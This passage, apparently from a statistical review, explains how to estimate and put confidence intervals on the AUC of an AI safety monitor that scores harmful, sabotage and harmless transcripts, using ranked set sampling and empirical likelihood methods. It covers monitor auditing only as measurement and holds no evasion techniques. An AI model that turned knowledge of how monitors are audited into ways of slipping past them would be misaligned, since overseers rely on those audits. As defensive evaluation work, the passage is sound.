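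### An unbiased estimate of the AUC

Sengupta and Mukhuti (2008) estimated $P(X>Y)$ itself. Engineers call this quantity reliability, where $X$ is the strength of a component and $Y$ is the stress on it. If $X$ is instead the monitor's score for a harmful output and $Y$ its score for a harmless one, and there are no ties, this probability is the AUC. Their estimate is the share of correctly ordered pairs in two ranked set samples. Mahdizadeh and Zamanzade report that Sengupta and Mukhuti showed this estimate to be more efficient than its counterpart from simple random samples, even with ranking errors.

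A small example shows why it is unbiased. The example uses the exponential distributions behind Hanley and McNeil's planning formula, with an AUC of 0.85, a set size of 2 and perfect ranking. For each combination of ranks, the table gives the probability that a harmful transcript outscores a harmless one.

| | Lower-ranked harmless | Higher-ranked harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked harmful | 0.850 | 0.628 | 0.739 |
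| Higher-ranked harmful | 0.988 | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| Average | 0.919 | 0.781 | 0.850 |

No single rank represents its group, but a balanced design uses all four rank combinations equally, and their average is the AUC. Ranking errors would change the four values but not their average of 0.850, because the rank distributions within each group would still average to that group's overall distribution.

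### The variance in two terms

The averages in the margins of that table also determine the variance. The average for a row is the mean placement value of the harmful transcripts in that rank stratum, or the chance that one of them outscores a random harmless transcript. Call these means $a_i$, and let $b_j$ be the corresponding averages for the harmless strata. Write $V_{\text{harmful}}$ and $V_{\text{harmless}}$ for the population variances of the two groups' placement values, and $m$ and $n$ for the numbers of measured transcripts. With set size $k$ in both groups,

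$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{1}{m}\left[V_{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a_i-\mathrm{AUC})^2\right] + \frac{1}{n}\left[V_{\text{harmless}} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(b_j-\mathrm{AUC})^2\right].$$

The harmful term comes from chance in which harmful transcripts were measured. A simple random sample might include too many that are easy to tell from harmless ones. As with a mean, ranking leaves only the variation within each rank stratum. The same is true of the harmless term, for the harmless transcripts.

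In the example, $V_{\text{harmful}}$ is 0.0586. The two harmful strata have means of 0.739 and 0.961, each 0.111 from the AUC, so ranking removes 0.0123 of it, about a fifth. $V_{\text{harmless}}$ is 0.0166, and ranking removes 0.0048 of it. With forty ratings per group, the standard error falls from 0.044 to 0.038. Simple random sampling would need about 52 ratings per group to match that. Nearly three quarters of the reduction in variance comes from ranking the harmful transcripts, so a lab with limited time for ranking should start with those.

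*Empirical Likelihood Inference for Area under the ROC Curve* (Moon, Wang and Lim, 2020) gives the exact variance, which has a further term divided by $mn$. That term is a quarter of the variance in Wolfe's case with four measurements, but less than 2% with forty ratings per group.

When the two groups are identical, the placement values are uniform, and the relative efficiency in large samples is $(k+1)/2$, the same as for the mean of a uniform variable. For set size 2, this is 150%, the figure Ghosh and Tiwari report. Their general formula, $k(k+1)/2$, is larger because it is based on $k$ times as many measurements for ranked sets.

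Takahasi and Wakimoto's upper limit for a mean also applies to each of the two terms, so the relative efficiency in a large balanced sample cannot exceed $(k+1)/2$ for any pair of continuous distributions. It will be lower for a good monitor, because at a high AUC most harmful transcripts have placement values close to 1 and a few have much lower ones, and balanced ranked sets improve precision little when the distribution is this skewed. In the exponential model with set size 2, the relative efficiency falls from 1.5 at an AUC of 0.5 to 1.29 at 0.85 and 1.12 at 0.95.

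### Errors between similar units

The Mann–Whitney estimate belongs to a family called U-statistics, which average a function over all pairs, or larger groups, of observations. In 1999, Presnell and Bohn extended the theory of ranked sets to the whole family, including cases where the ranking is imperfect. They also found that a common way of modelling ranking errors was wrong in general.

In *Calculations and Discussion of the Examples*, a companion note to that paper, Presnell and Bohn (1997) ask the reader to imagine taking two books from a shelf and guessing which has more pages. The guess is easy if one is much thicker and close to a coin toss if they are nearly the same length, so the chance of an error depends on the pair. The common model, which Mahdizadeh and Zamanzade trace to Bohn and Wolfe's 1994 paper, instead gives each mix-up a fixed probability, whatever the actual values.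 The ranker in the earlier example, who picked the lowest of three plots nine times in ten, fits this common model.

In one case, Presnell and Bohn apply Dell and Clutter's model to normally distributed scores, with a set size of 2 and ranking errors whose standard deviation is half that of the scores. This ranker orders about 85% of pairs correctly. If the two groups are identical, the variances they calculate imply a relative efficiency of 1.35, compared with 1.5 for perfect ranking. The fixed-probability formula gives only 1.20 for the same 85%. In another case, where the ranker orders only two thirds of pairs correctly, the relative efficiency is 1.09, while the formula gives 1.04.

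The formula is too pessimistic in both cases because it assumes that errors are spread evenly. Most of these rankers' errors swap units with similar values, which does little harm. For the same reason, the share of pairs a ranker orders correctly is a poor guide to its usefulness unless one also knows how far apart the values in the misordered pairs were.

### The groups must be known first

Every set in this theory comes from a single group. Ghosh and Tiwari compared prostate cancer death rates from 1991–1992 with those from 1999–2000 to see whether a new screening test had made a difference. Each rate's year determines its group, so they could draw the two samples separately.

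Moon and Ahn go through the same steps for an AUC, using US health survey data on 3,540 people. They want to know how well fasting blood sugar separates people with diabetes from people without it. Measuring fasting blood sugar requires at least eight hours without food, so they rank people by a different blood test that needs no preparation. They split the data by diabetes status, then draw sets of three people within each group, rank each set by the easier test, and take the fasting measurement of one person from each set, for a total of thirty per group. Diabetes status corresponds to the label, fasting blood sugar to the monitor score, and the easier test to the ranker.

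Moon and Ahn cite a correlation of 0.81 between the two blood tests as evidence of strong ranking. But they calculated it across both groups together, so some of it may arise because people with diabetes have higher values on both tests. The gain depends on how well the easy test orders people within each group.

The same caution applies to the lab that pays an expert to rate sabotage and ordinary transcripts. A small model that ranks for this study compares sabotage transcripts only with each other, so it needs to predict which of three the expert will find most suspicious. A model that is excellent at detecting sabotage could still rank poorly if it gives nearly all the sabotage transcripts the same high score.

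In a monitor audit, auditors cannot draw a set of three harmful transcripts before labeling, and ranking saves no effort on scoring. They could still draw sets from the mixed pool, rank the transcripts in each set by monitor score, and label one from each set. The numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts labeled would then be random, so the variance formula above, which treats $m$ and $n$ as fixed, would not apply without changes. Because a balanced design labels each rank equally often, it would find the same number of harmful transcripts on average as simple random sampling.

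## 1988 to 2006: empirical likelihood intervals for the AUC

The standard 95% interval works worst when the AUC is close to one. One reason is its symmetry, which let it run past 1 for the dozen transcripts. Another is that when the estimate is too high, its standard error tends to be too small. Suppose the sample had contained a harmful transcript with a score of 85 instead of the one with 35. The estimated AUC would rise from 0.828 to 0.953. The standard error would fall from 0.137 to 0.057, because the sample would no longer contain a harmful transcript that scored below half of the harmless ones. The interval would run from 0.84 to 1.07. If the true AUC is 0.828, this interval misses it because it is centered too high and is too narrow.

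When a monitor is good, harmful transcripts with low scores are rare, and many samples contain too few of them. Zhao, Ding and Zhou, in *Confidence Intervals for AUC and pAUC by Empirical Likelihood*, simulated 1,000 samples of 60 harmless and 40 harmful cases, with a true AUC of 0.814. The standard 95% interval lay entirely above the true value in 6.2% of samples and entirely below it in 1.1%, whereas a well-balanced interval would miss 2.5% of the time on each side. Statisticians have proposed many alternatives, but Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, note that many of them also perform poorly when the AUC is large or the sample is small.

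### Empirical likelihood for a mean

Owen set out the general method in *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Intervals for a Single Functional* (1988). Suppose an auditor labeled five transcripts in 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 minutes, an average of 6. We can use the method to test whether 9 minutes is a plausible long-run average.

Empirical likelihood treats the five observed values as the only possible ones and assigns each a probability, called its weight. The product of the five weights measures how likely the observed data are under those weights. Equal weights of 0.2 give the largest product, and the weighted mean of the values is then their ordinary average, 6. To test a mean of 9, one finds the weights with the largest product among those that give a weighted mean of 9.

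| Minutes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with no restriction | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Best weights for a mean of 9 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

For $N$ observations $x_i$ and a proposed mean $\mu$, calculus gives the best weights as

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N\,[1+\lambda(x_i-\mu)]}, \qquad \text{where } \lambda \text{ solves } \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_i-\mu}{1+\lambda(x_i-\mu)} = 0.$$

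The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights tilt to reach the proposed mean. A computer finds its value, here −0.0775, by trying numbers until the sum is zero. The likelihood ratio $R(\mu)$ is the product of the best weights divided by the product of the equal weights. For a mean of 9 it is 0.53, so the data are about half as likely under the tilted weights as under the equal ones.

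Owen proved that if the proposed mean is the true one, $-2\log R$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. This is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable, so 95% of its values are below $1.96^2$, or 3.84. Wilks proved the corresponding result in 1938 for likelihoods with a fixed number of parameters. Owen called the extension to empirical likelihood perhaps surprising, because the number of weights grows with the sample.

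For a mean of 9, $-2\log R$ is 1.26, well below 3.84, so 9 belongs in the 95% interval. Repeating this test for other means gives an interval from 3.2 to 11.4 minutes, which extends 2.8 below the average and 5.4 above it. The normal interval runs from 1.0 to 11.0, and its lower end is half the shortest time observed. Five observations are far too few to trust the chi-square approximation, but they show why the empirical likelihood interval extends further above the average than below it. Raising the mean only requires putting more weight on the 16, while lowering it to 3 requires taking nearly all the weight off the 16 and much of it off the 5.

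No weighted average of the five times can be below 2 or above 16, so the interval stays within the range of the data. Owen had to restrict the weights to observed values. Otherwise, a tiny weight on an enormous number could produce any mean while barely lowering the likelihood, and the interval would be infinitely long. The restriction is an advantage for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Owen credits Thomas and Grunkemeier with the first use of empirical likelihood ratios, in 1975, for survival probabilities, where their intervals could be asymmetric and never left the range from 0 to 1.

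In large samples, Owen's intervals agree with the normal ones, so any advantage must appear in small samples. Owen drew 1,000 samples of 20 from a very skewed distribution, the squares of standard normal values, and computed 90% intervals for the mean. Empirical likelihood covered the true mean 87.2% of the time, and the usual interval based on Student's t covered it 83.9% of the time. Replacing the chi-square cutoff with one obtained by resampling the data raised the coverage of empirical likelihood to 90.6%. The asymmetry of the empirical likelihood intervals only partly corrected for the skew, since 121 of the 1,000 intervals fell entirely below the true mean and 7 entirely above it, compared with 148 and 13 for the t intervals.

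### Qin and Zhou's interval for the AUC

The AUC is also a mean, the average placement value of the harmful transcripts. *Empirical Likelihood Inference for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Qin and Zhou, 2005), a working paper published in *Biometrics* the next year, applies Owen's method to these values. For a proposed AUC $\theta$, the method finds the weights on the harmful transcripts that have the largest product among those that make the weighted mean placement value equal to $\theta$.

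If the whole distribution of harmless scores were known, the placement values of randomly drawn harmful transcripts would be independent, and Owen's theorem would apply unchanged. But the analyst has to estimate that distribution from the sampled harmless transcripts, so the placement values all depend on the same sample and are not independent. In the dozen transcripts, leaving out the harmless one that scored 74 would raise two of the four placement values, from 0.8125 to 0.93 and from 0.5 to 0.57.

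The likelihood ratio takes no account of this shared error. In large samples, $-2\log R(\theta)$ is close to the squared distance between the estimate and $\theta$, divided by a variance that reflects only the chance in which harmful transcripts the sample contains. In the notation used earlier, that variance is $V_{\text{harmful}}/m$, but the true variance of the AUC estimate also includes $V_{\text{harmless}}/n$. The statistic is therefore too large on average, and the interval would be too short. Qin and Zhou proved that the limit is a scaled chi-square distribution, which means that multiplying the statistic by a constant restores the ordinary one. The constant amounts to the variance the likelihood accounts for divided by the full variance,

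$$r = \frac{V_{\text{harmful}}/m}{V_{\text{harmful}}/m + V_{\text{harmless}}/n},$$

and the 95% interval contains every $\theta$ for which $r \times [-2\log R(\theta)]$ is at most 3.84.

In the exponential example with an AUC of 0.85, the two variances were 0.0586 and 0.0166. With equal groups, $r$ is 0.78, and an interval without the correction would cover the true AUC only about 92% of the time, however large the sample. With 40 harmful and 980 harmless transcripts, $r$ is 0.99 and the correction hardly matters, because 980 scores are enough to estimate the distribution of harmless scores well.

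The same thing happens whenever an analyst plugs an estimate into an empirical likelihood. Hjort, McKeague and Van Keilegom (2009) proved a general theorem about this in *Extending the scope of empirical likelihood*. If the variance the likelihood accounts for equals the actual variance after plugging in, the ordinary chi-square limit holds. If the two variances differ, the limit for a single quantity is a chi-square variable multiplied by their ratio. The paper also offers a resampling method for problems where the actual variance is hard to work out. The AUC doesn't need it, because DeLong's formula already estimates the full variance, though a different sampling design such as ranked sets needs its own version of the constant.

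For the dozen transcripts, the placement values are 1, 1, 0.8125 and 0.5. Qin and Zhou estimate $V_{\text{harmful}}$ by the average squared deviation of these values from their mean, and here that average is 0.0417. Dividing it by four and then by the squared standard error, which is 0.0189, gives $r = 0.55$, so $-2\log R$ can go up to 6.96. The interval runs from 0.57 to 0.99. It can't go below the smallest placement value, 0.5, which is an arbitrary limit with only four harmful transcripts. If every harmful transcript had outscored every harmless one, all the placement values would be 1 and the interval would contain only 1.

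### Coverage in Qin and Zhou's simulations

Qin and Zhou simulated diagnostic tests with true AUCs of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The test scores followed normal, log-normal or exponential distributions, and the diseased group's scores were more spread out than the healthy group's. Each group had 50 to 100 people, and they simulated 10,000 samples for every setting. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for the AUC when the scores were normal. The logit interval in the last column is a normal interval for $\log[\mathrm{AUC}/(1-\mathrm{AUC})]$, converted back to the AUC scale so that it stays between 0 and 1.

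| True AUC | People per group | Empirical likelihood | Normal interval | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 94.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| 0.90 | 50 | 93.5% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 89.6% | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 93.4% | 91.4% | 93.7% |

Empirical likelihood had better coverage than the normal interval in every row of the table. Qin and Zhou say that it greatly outperforms the normal interval at high AUCs, which overstates a gain of one or two percentage points. At an AUC of 0.95 with 50 people per group, both intervals missed the true AUC about twice as often as they should. The gain was larger for log-normal scores with 100 people per group, where coverage was 94.9% for empirical likelihood and 89.9% for the normal interval.

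The logit interval is a stronger competitor. For normal scores, it covered the true AUC more often than the empirical likelihood interval at all fifteen combinations of AUC and group size, and it was only slightly longer. Qin and Zhou object that it fails when the estimated AUC is 1, because the logit is then infinite, and their tables have blanks where this happened. But their own interval shrinks to a point in that case, so neither method helps an auditor whose sample shows perfect separation. They also tried resampling intervals. One of these, the percentile-t bootstrap, had 94.9% coverage at an AUC of 0.95 with 50 per group, but it was more than 50% longer than the empirical likelihood interval.

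Their real-data example is a hand-held skin microscope for detecting melanoma, tested on 21 patients with the disease and 51 with benign lesions. The estimated AUC was 0.900, with an interval from 0.812 to 0.955. The interval extends further below the estimate than above it, as it should for an AUC near 1. They also extended the method to studies at several hospitals. The score distributions can differ between hospitals as long as the AUC is the same, and the limiting distribution becomes that of a weighted sum of chi-square variables. A developer with separate deployments could use this version if they can reasonably assume that the monitor has the same AUC in all of them.

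### Weights on both groups

Zhao and colleagues object that the plug-in method still needs a variance estimate to calculate the scale, although one attraction of Owen's original method was that it needed none. They put weights $u_i$ on the harmful transcripts and separate weights $v_j$ on the harmless ones. If $h_{ij}$ is the number of points that harmful transcript $i$ and harmless transcript $j$ contribute to the Mann–Whitney count, the weights must satisfy

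$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_i v_j h_{ij} = \theta.$$

The likelihood now includes the uncertainty about the harmless scores, and $-2\log R$ has the ordinary chi-square limit with no scale factor. Zhao and colleagues take this theorem from a book by Owen. Both groups must be large, but their sizes need not be similar, which suits a pool where harm is rare.

This method is harder to compute because the condition multiplies unknown weights by each other. Zhao and colleagues start from equal weights, solve for the multiplier, update both sets of weights and repeat until the multiplier settles. *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Test/Confidence Interval for AUC or pAUC* (Zhou, Ding and Zhao, 2025) describes their R package, which automates these steps and finds each end of the interval by moving away from the estimate until the statistic reaches 3.84. The package can also test the difference between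 two AUCs measured on the same cases, as when two monitors score the same transcripts. Another function handles the partial AUC, the area under only part of the curve, such as the part where the monitor flags at most 20% of harmless transcripts.

In the simulation with 60 harmless and 40 harmful cases, the two-sample interval covered the true AUC 95.4% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the standard interval, and was slightly shorter. The true AUC fell beyond one end of the two-sample interval 2.6% of the time and beyond the other end 2.0% of the time. Zhao and colleagues write that their method beat its competitors in every situation they simulated. But for the full AUC, they simulated only two true values, 0.714 and 0.814, and compared their method with the standard interval and a bootstrap, not with Qin and Zhou's method. With 1,000 samples per setting, differences of less than about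 one percentage point could be due to chance.

### The jackknife variant

Jing, Yuan and Zhou, in *Jackknife empirical likelihood*, avoid the products of weights in a different way. They turn the AUC estimate into an average of single numbers, one per transcript, and then apply Owen's method for a mean. Chen and Ning (2016), in *Adjusted Jackknife Empirical Likelihood*, give the recipe. With $N$ transcripts in total, leave out transcript $i$, recalculate the AUC, and compute the pseudo-value

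$$\hat V_i = N\,\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}} - (N-1)\,\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{(-i)}.$$

Among the twelve transcripts, leaving out the harmful one that scored 35 raises the AUC from 0.828 to 0.9375, so its pseudo-value is 12 × 0.828 − 11 × 0.9375, or −0.375. The twelve pseudo-values average 0.828. They are approximately independent in large samples, and $-2\log R$ again has an unscaled chi-square limit. The analyst has to solve only one equation, for one multiplier.

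Here are all four intervals for the dozen transcripts.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.56 to 1.10 |
| Qin and Zhou's plug-in empirical likelihood | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Two-sample empirical likelihood | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| Jackknife empirical likelihood | 0.49 to 1.07 |

The jackknife interval extends above 1 because the pseudo-values range from −0.375 to 1.458. Empirical likelihood keeps an interval within the range of the numbers it weights, but pseudo-values can fall outside the AUC's range of 0 to 1.

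For exponential scores with a true AUC of 0.9, Chen and Ning found that nominal 95% jackknife intervals covered the true value 83.7% of the time with 10 cases in each group, 87.8% with 15 in each, and 95.0% with 35 in one group and 30 in the other. When a candidate AUC is outside the range of the pseudo-values, no weights exist for it. They proposed adding one artificial observation so that weights always exist, but this raised coverage by less than one percentage point.

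*A Generalized Empirical Likelihood Approach for Two-Group Comparisons Given a U-Statistic Constraint* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2015) compared several methods at AUCs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. It found that the jackknife could be too conservative when the groups differed in size, making its intervals longer than necessary, and that it might need much larger samples. The paper's explanation is that Owen's theory requires all the values to come from one distribution, and the pseudo-values of the two groups do not. The mismatch can be large in an audit. With 20 harmful and 980 harmless transcripts, the pseudo-value formula multiplies the differences between the harmful placement values by about 53 and barely changes those between the harmless ones.

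Yu and colleagues instead assign a weight to each harmful–harmless pair and rescale the result using a variance estimate. In their simulations, this kept error rates closer to 5% than the plug-in, jackknife and normal methods, especially at an AUC of 0.95. The simulations didn't include the two-sample method of Zhao and colleagues, which needs no variance estimate and, unlike the jackknife, can't produce an interval that extends above 1.

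## 2016 to 2025: empirical likelihood intervals for the AUC from ranked sets

Qin and Zhou's interval assumes a simple random sample from each group. A lab that ranks transcripts before paying an expert to rate them could use it, but the interval would be wider than necessary because it doesn't use the ranks. From 2016 on, statisticians developed intervals that use the ranks, first by smoothing the scores and later by adapting empirical likelihood.

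### Kernel estimates and the choice of bandwidth

The Mann–Whitney estimate gives a pair a full point whenever the harmful transcript scores higher, however small the margin. In 2016 Mahdizadeh and Zamanzade proposed a smoother rule for ranked sets, in which the credit depends on the margin. If $X_i$ are the harmful scores and $Y_j$ the harmless ones, their kernel estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{kernel}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\frac{X_i-Y_j}{t}\right), \qquad t=\sqrt{h_1^2+h_2^2}.$$

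Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The bandwidths $h_1$ and $h_2$ set how widely the method spreads out each observed score. If $t$ is 10 points, a harmful transcript that scores 5 points above a harmless one counts as 0.69, and one that scores 5 points below counts as 0.31. In *Rank-Based Kernel Estimation of the Area under the ROC Curve*, Yin, Hao and colleagues studied the same estimator in the same year and based a confidence interval on it.

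Smoothing makes the estimate less variable but pulls it toward 0.5, since correctly ordered pairs lose some credit and wrongly ordered pairs gain some. For normal scores with equal spread and a true AUC of 0.90, setting the bandwidth $t$ to one standard deviation lowers the average estimate to 0.85. A smaller bandwidth reduces this bias but also loses most of the reduction in variance.

Mahdizadeh and Zamanzade tried four standard rules for choosing the bandwidth, all designed for simple random samples. The table shows their results for normal scores with set size 3, perfect ranking and one cycle per group. Each entry is the mean squared error of the Mann–Whitney estimate divided by that of the kernel estimate, so a value below 1 means smoothing increased the error.

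| True AUC | Integrated squared error rule | Unbiased cross-validation | Biased cross-validation | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 4.35 | 1.36 |
| 0.7 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 1.18 |

The large gains in the first row are easy to get, because an estimator that pulls its estimates toward 0.5 does well when the true AUC is 0.5. At an AUC of 0.9, three of the four rules made the error about two and a half times as large. With set size 10, even the plug-in rule did worse than the Mann–Whitney estimate at 0.9, with a ratio of 0.61, and the ratios for two of the other rules fell to 0.09.

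The kernel estimate also depends on the gaps between scores, so converting a monitor's scores to log-odds can change the estimate even though the AUC stays the same.

### Intervals without smoothing

Mahdizadeh and Zamanzade (2018), in *Interval estimation of P(X < Y) in ranked set sampling*, returned to the Mann–Whitney estimate, which is a plain count of pairs. They proved that the estimate from balanced ranked sets is approximately normal in large samples, and they estimated its variance from the variation within each rank stratum. Their interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, cut off at 0 and 1.

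They compared it with several alternatives. Two jackknife versions leave out whole cycles because the individual measurements in a ranked set sample don't all have the same distribution. The bootstrap versions imitate the design by drawing a set of values from the data, sorting them and keeping the one with the required rank. This sorting is always correct, so the bootstrap assumes perfect ranking even if the original ranker made mistakes.

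The next table gives the coverage and average length of 95% intervals with 10 measurements per group, normal scores, an AUC of 0.75 and perfect ranking. Each setting has 5,000 pairs of samples.

| Interval | Simple random | Set size 2 | Set size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.2%, length 0.426 | 91.5%, length 0.366 | 90.8%, length 0.272 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 91.9%, length 0.416 | 92.7%, length 0.365 | 94.0%, length 0.288 |
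| Bootstrap-t | 99.7%, length 0.737 | 98.2%, length 0.571 | 97.7%, length 0.439 |

Sets of five shortened the normal interval by more than a third but barely changed its coverage, which was already too low. Mahdizadeh and Zamanzade also tested no AUC above 0.75, where symmetric intervals perform worst.

### Moon, Wang and Lim's interval

By then, researchers had applied empirical likelihood to ranked sets, but not to the AUC. In 2009, *Empirical likelihood for balanced ranked-set sampled data*, by Liu, Lin and Zhang, covered one-sample and two-sample problems, mainly means and differences between means. Their method works only for balanced designs and gives every measurement in a cycle the same weight, which Moon and colleagues argue wastes information. The method Moon and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in 2022 extends Qin and Zhou's interval to balanced and unbalanced ranked sets.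 It needs neither a bandwidth nor Bohn and Wolfe's location-shift assumption.

In the balanced case, suppose both groups use set size $k$, with $m$ harmful and $n$ harmless measurements in total. Let $p_{is}$ be the placement value of the $s$-th harmful transcript in rank stratum $i$, calculated from all $n$ harmless measurements. The average of these values is the Mann–Whitney estimate of the AUC.

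As in Qin and Zhou's method, the weights $w_{is}$ on the harmful transcripts have the largest product subject to

$$\sum_{i,s} w_{is}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i,s} w_{is}\,(p_{is}-\theta)=0.$$

The best weights have the same form as in Owen's method for a mean, with a multiplier $\lambda$, and the log ratio is

$$-2\log R(\theta)=2\sum_{i,s}\log\big[1+\lambda(p_{is}-\theta)\big].$$

None of this uses the ranks. The likelihood treats the harmful measurements as if they came from a simple random sample, and the ranks enter only through the scale factor. To calculate it, take the sample variance of the placement values within each harmful rank stratum, dividing by one less than the number of measurements, and average these variances over the $k$ strata. Call the result $W_{\text{harmful}}$. Do the same for the harmless transcripts, using the share of harmful scores above each one, to get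 $W_{\text{harmless}}$. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of all the harmful placement values from $\theta$. The scale factor is then

$$r=\frac{D/m}{W_{\text{harmful}}/m+W_{\text{harmless}}/n}.$$

As before, the 95% cutoff for $r\times[-2\log R(\theta)]$ is 3.84. In practice, Moon and colleagues calculate $r$ once, at the estimated AUC, instead of recalculating it for each $\theta$.

Their theorem for balanced designs states that the scaled log ratio has a chi-square limit with one degree of freedom at the true AUC. The proof first shows that $\lambda$ is close to zero in large samples, so that

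$$-2\log R(\theta)\approx\frac{(\hat\theta-\theta)^2}{D/m}.$$

Multiplying by $r$ replaces $D/m$ with the estimated variance of $\hat\theta$. The result is the square of an approximately standard normal variable, which has the required distribution. The proof also shows that the variance estimate is slightly too large on average, though the excess becomes negligible as the samples grow.

The theorem assumes consistent rankings, meaning that the rank distributions average to the population distribution. Random sets satisfy this even if the ranker makes mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the set size stays fixed while the number of cycles grows, so it offers little assurance about a design with large sets and only two or three measurements per rank.

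The ranks change $r$, and a larger $r$ gives a shorter interval. In the exponential example with an AUC of 0.85 and 40 measurements per group, Qin and Zhou's factor was 0.78. With set size 2 and perfect ranking, the denominator excludes the variation between rank strata, so the factor rises to 1.01. With 980 harmless measurements, it is 1.25. Applied to the balanced sample of 40 per group, Qin and Zhou's formula would give an interval that is about 14% too long and covers the true AUC about 97% of the time.

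### Twelve ratings

In this invented example, an expert can rate only six harmful and six harmless transcripts for suspiciousness, from 0 to 10. A small model first ranks the two transcripts within each of six harmful pairs and six harmless pairs. In each group, the expert rates the lower-ranked transcript from three pairs and the higher-ranked one from the other three. The last three columns describe the share of transcripts in the other group that each rating orders correctly.

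| Group and rank | Ratings | Shares ordered correctly | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, lower | 3.5, 6, 8 | 1/2, 5/6, 1 | 0.778 | 0.065 |
| Harmful, higher | 6.5, 9, 10 | 5/6, 1, 1 | 0.944 | 0.009 |
| Harmless, lower | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 5/6 | 0.944 | 0.009 |
| Harmless, higher | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 5/6, 1/2 | 0.778 | 0.065 |

Of the 36 pairs, 31 are in the right order, so the estimated AUC is 0.861. The two harmful variances average 1/27, and so do the two harmless ones. The squared standard error is therefore (1/27)/6 + (1/27)/6, or 1/81, which makes the standard error 1/9, or 0.111. The normal interval runs from 0.64 to 1.08.

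The placement values of the six harmful outputs have a mean squared distance of 0.0316 from 0.861. Dividing this by 6 and then by 1/81 gives $r=0.427$, so the empirical likelihood interval contains the AUC values for which $-2\log R$ is at most 3.84/0.427, or 9.0.

To test an AUC of 0.65, the method reweights the transcripts so that their mean placement value falls from 0.861 to 0.65. The weights that do this with the highest likelihood are 0.64 on the transcript with placement value 1/2, 0.09 on each of the two with 5/6, and 0.06 on each of the three with 1. They give $-2\log R=5.90$. Unscaled, this would rule out 0.65 because it exceeds the cutoff of 3.84, but the scale factor reduces it to 2.52, so 0.65 stays in the interval. Repeating the test for other values gives an interval from 0.61 to 0.99.

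Using the ranks barely narrows this interval. DeLong's formula, which ignores them, gives a standard error of 0.112 instead of 0.111. Removing the variation between strata lowers the estimated variance, but estimating each stratum's mean from three ratings cancels most of that gain. Ranking helps on average over many samples, but a sample this small can easily fail to show the benefit.

### Unbalanced designs

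In an unbalanced design, rank stratum $i$ contains $m_i$ harmful measurements, and these numbers differ. Moon and colleagues average the placement values within each stratum and then average the $k$ results, just as one would for an unbalanced mean. They give the harmless strata equal influence on the placement values in the same way. The condition on the weights becomes

$$\sum_{i,s}\frac{w_{is}}{k\,m_i}\,(p_{is}-\theta)=0,$$

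with the weights again adding up to 1. Dividing by $m_i$ stops the strata with more measurements from dominating. The May 2022 text prints a different condition for the sum of the weights, which would center the interval on the plain average of all the placement values. However, its formula for the best weights corresponds to the condition given here.

The second theorem states that a scaled log ratio has the same chi-square limit for unbalanced designs, as long as every stratum has at least two measurements and the number in each keeps growing. The scale factor uses plain averages of the within-stratum variances, divided by the total numbers of measurements, as in a balanced design. But the variance of an unbalanced estimate depends on how many measurements each stratum has. The proof consists only of a remark that the balanced argument works with small changes, but the scale factor isn't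 valid if the strata's shares of the measurements stay unequal.

The repair is to divide each stratum's contribution by its own count. If $D_i$ is the average squared distance from $\theta$ in harmful stratum $i$, $s_i^2$ the sample variance within it, and $u_j^2$ and $n_j$ the variance and count in harmless stratum $j$, the factor should be

$$r=\frac{\sum_i D_i/m_i}{\sum_i s_i^2/m_i+\sum_j u_j^2/n_j}.$$

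This equals the published factor when the design is balanced, and otherwise the difference is often small. In the exponential example, with 28 lower-ranked and 12 higher-ranked harmful transcripts and a balanced design for the 40 harmless ones, the published factor makes the interval about 2% too long in large samples.

### Simulated scores

Moon and colleagues tested their intervals on normal, log-normal and uniform scores, with true AUCs of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Each group had 20, 40 or 80 measurements, and the sets contained two or four units. They drew 5,000 samples for each setting and compared the new interval with Qin and Zhou's interval from simple random samples and with the kernel interval from ranked sets.

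Coverage for both empirical likelihood methods was close to 95%, except in small samples with a high AUC. In most settings the ranked set interval was shorter at similar coverage. Its advantage shrank as the ranking got worse but remained at the lowest ranking quality tested.

They describe that lowest quality as a correlation of 0.7 between the ranker and the score, but the formula they print gives a different value. It multiplies the random error by $1-\rho^2$, while a correlation of $\rho$ requires $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If the simulations used the printed formula, the settings labeled 0.7 and 0.9 had true correlations of about 0.81 and 0.98, and the results would show less about poor rankers than they seem to.

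The kernel interval had lower coverage than the others, particularly when the AUC was near 1. It did worst for log-normal scores, where the estimates were too low and most intervals missed the true AUC. These scores are exponentials of the normal scores in the first simulation, so their order is the same. With perfect ranking, methods that count pairs must therefore perform equally well on both. The kernel method fails on the log-normal scores because it depends on the gaps between scores.

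Moon and colleagues tested unbalanced designs with perfect ranking and a set size of 2. They varied the share of lower-ranked units from 30% to 70% in the diseased group, which corresponds to the harmful transcripts. When the AUC was close to 1, measuring more of the lower-ranked units gave shorter intervals and better coverage, because the higher-ranked units nearly always outscore the non-diseased group. The balanced design gave the shortest intervals when the AUC was relatively low.

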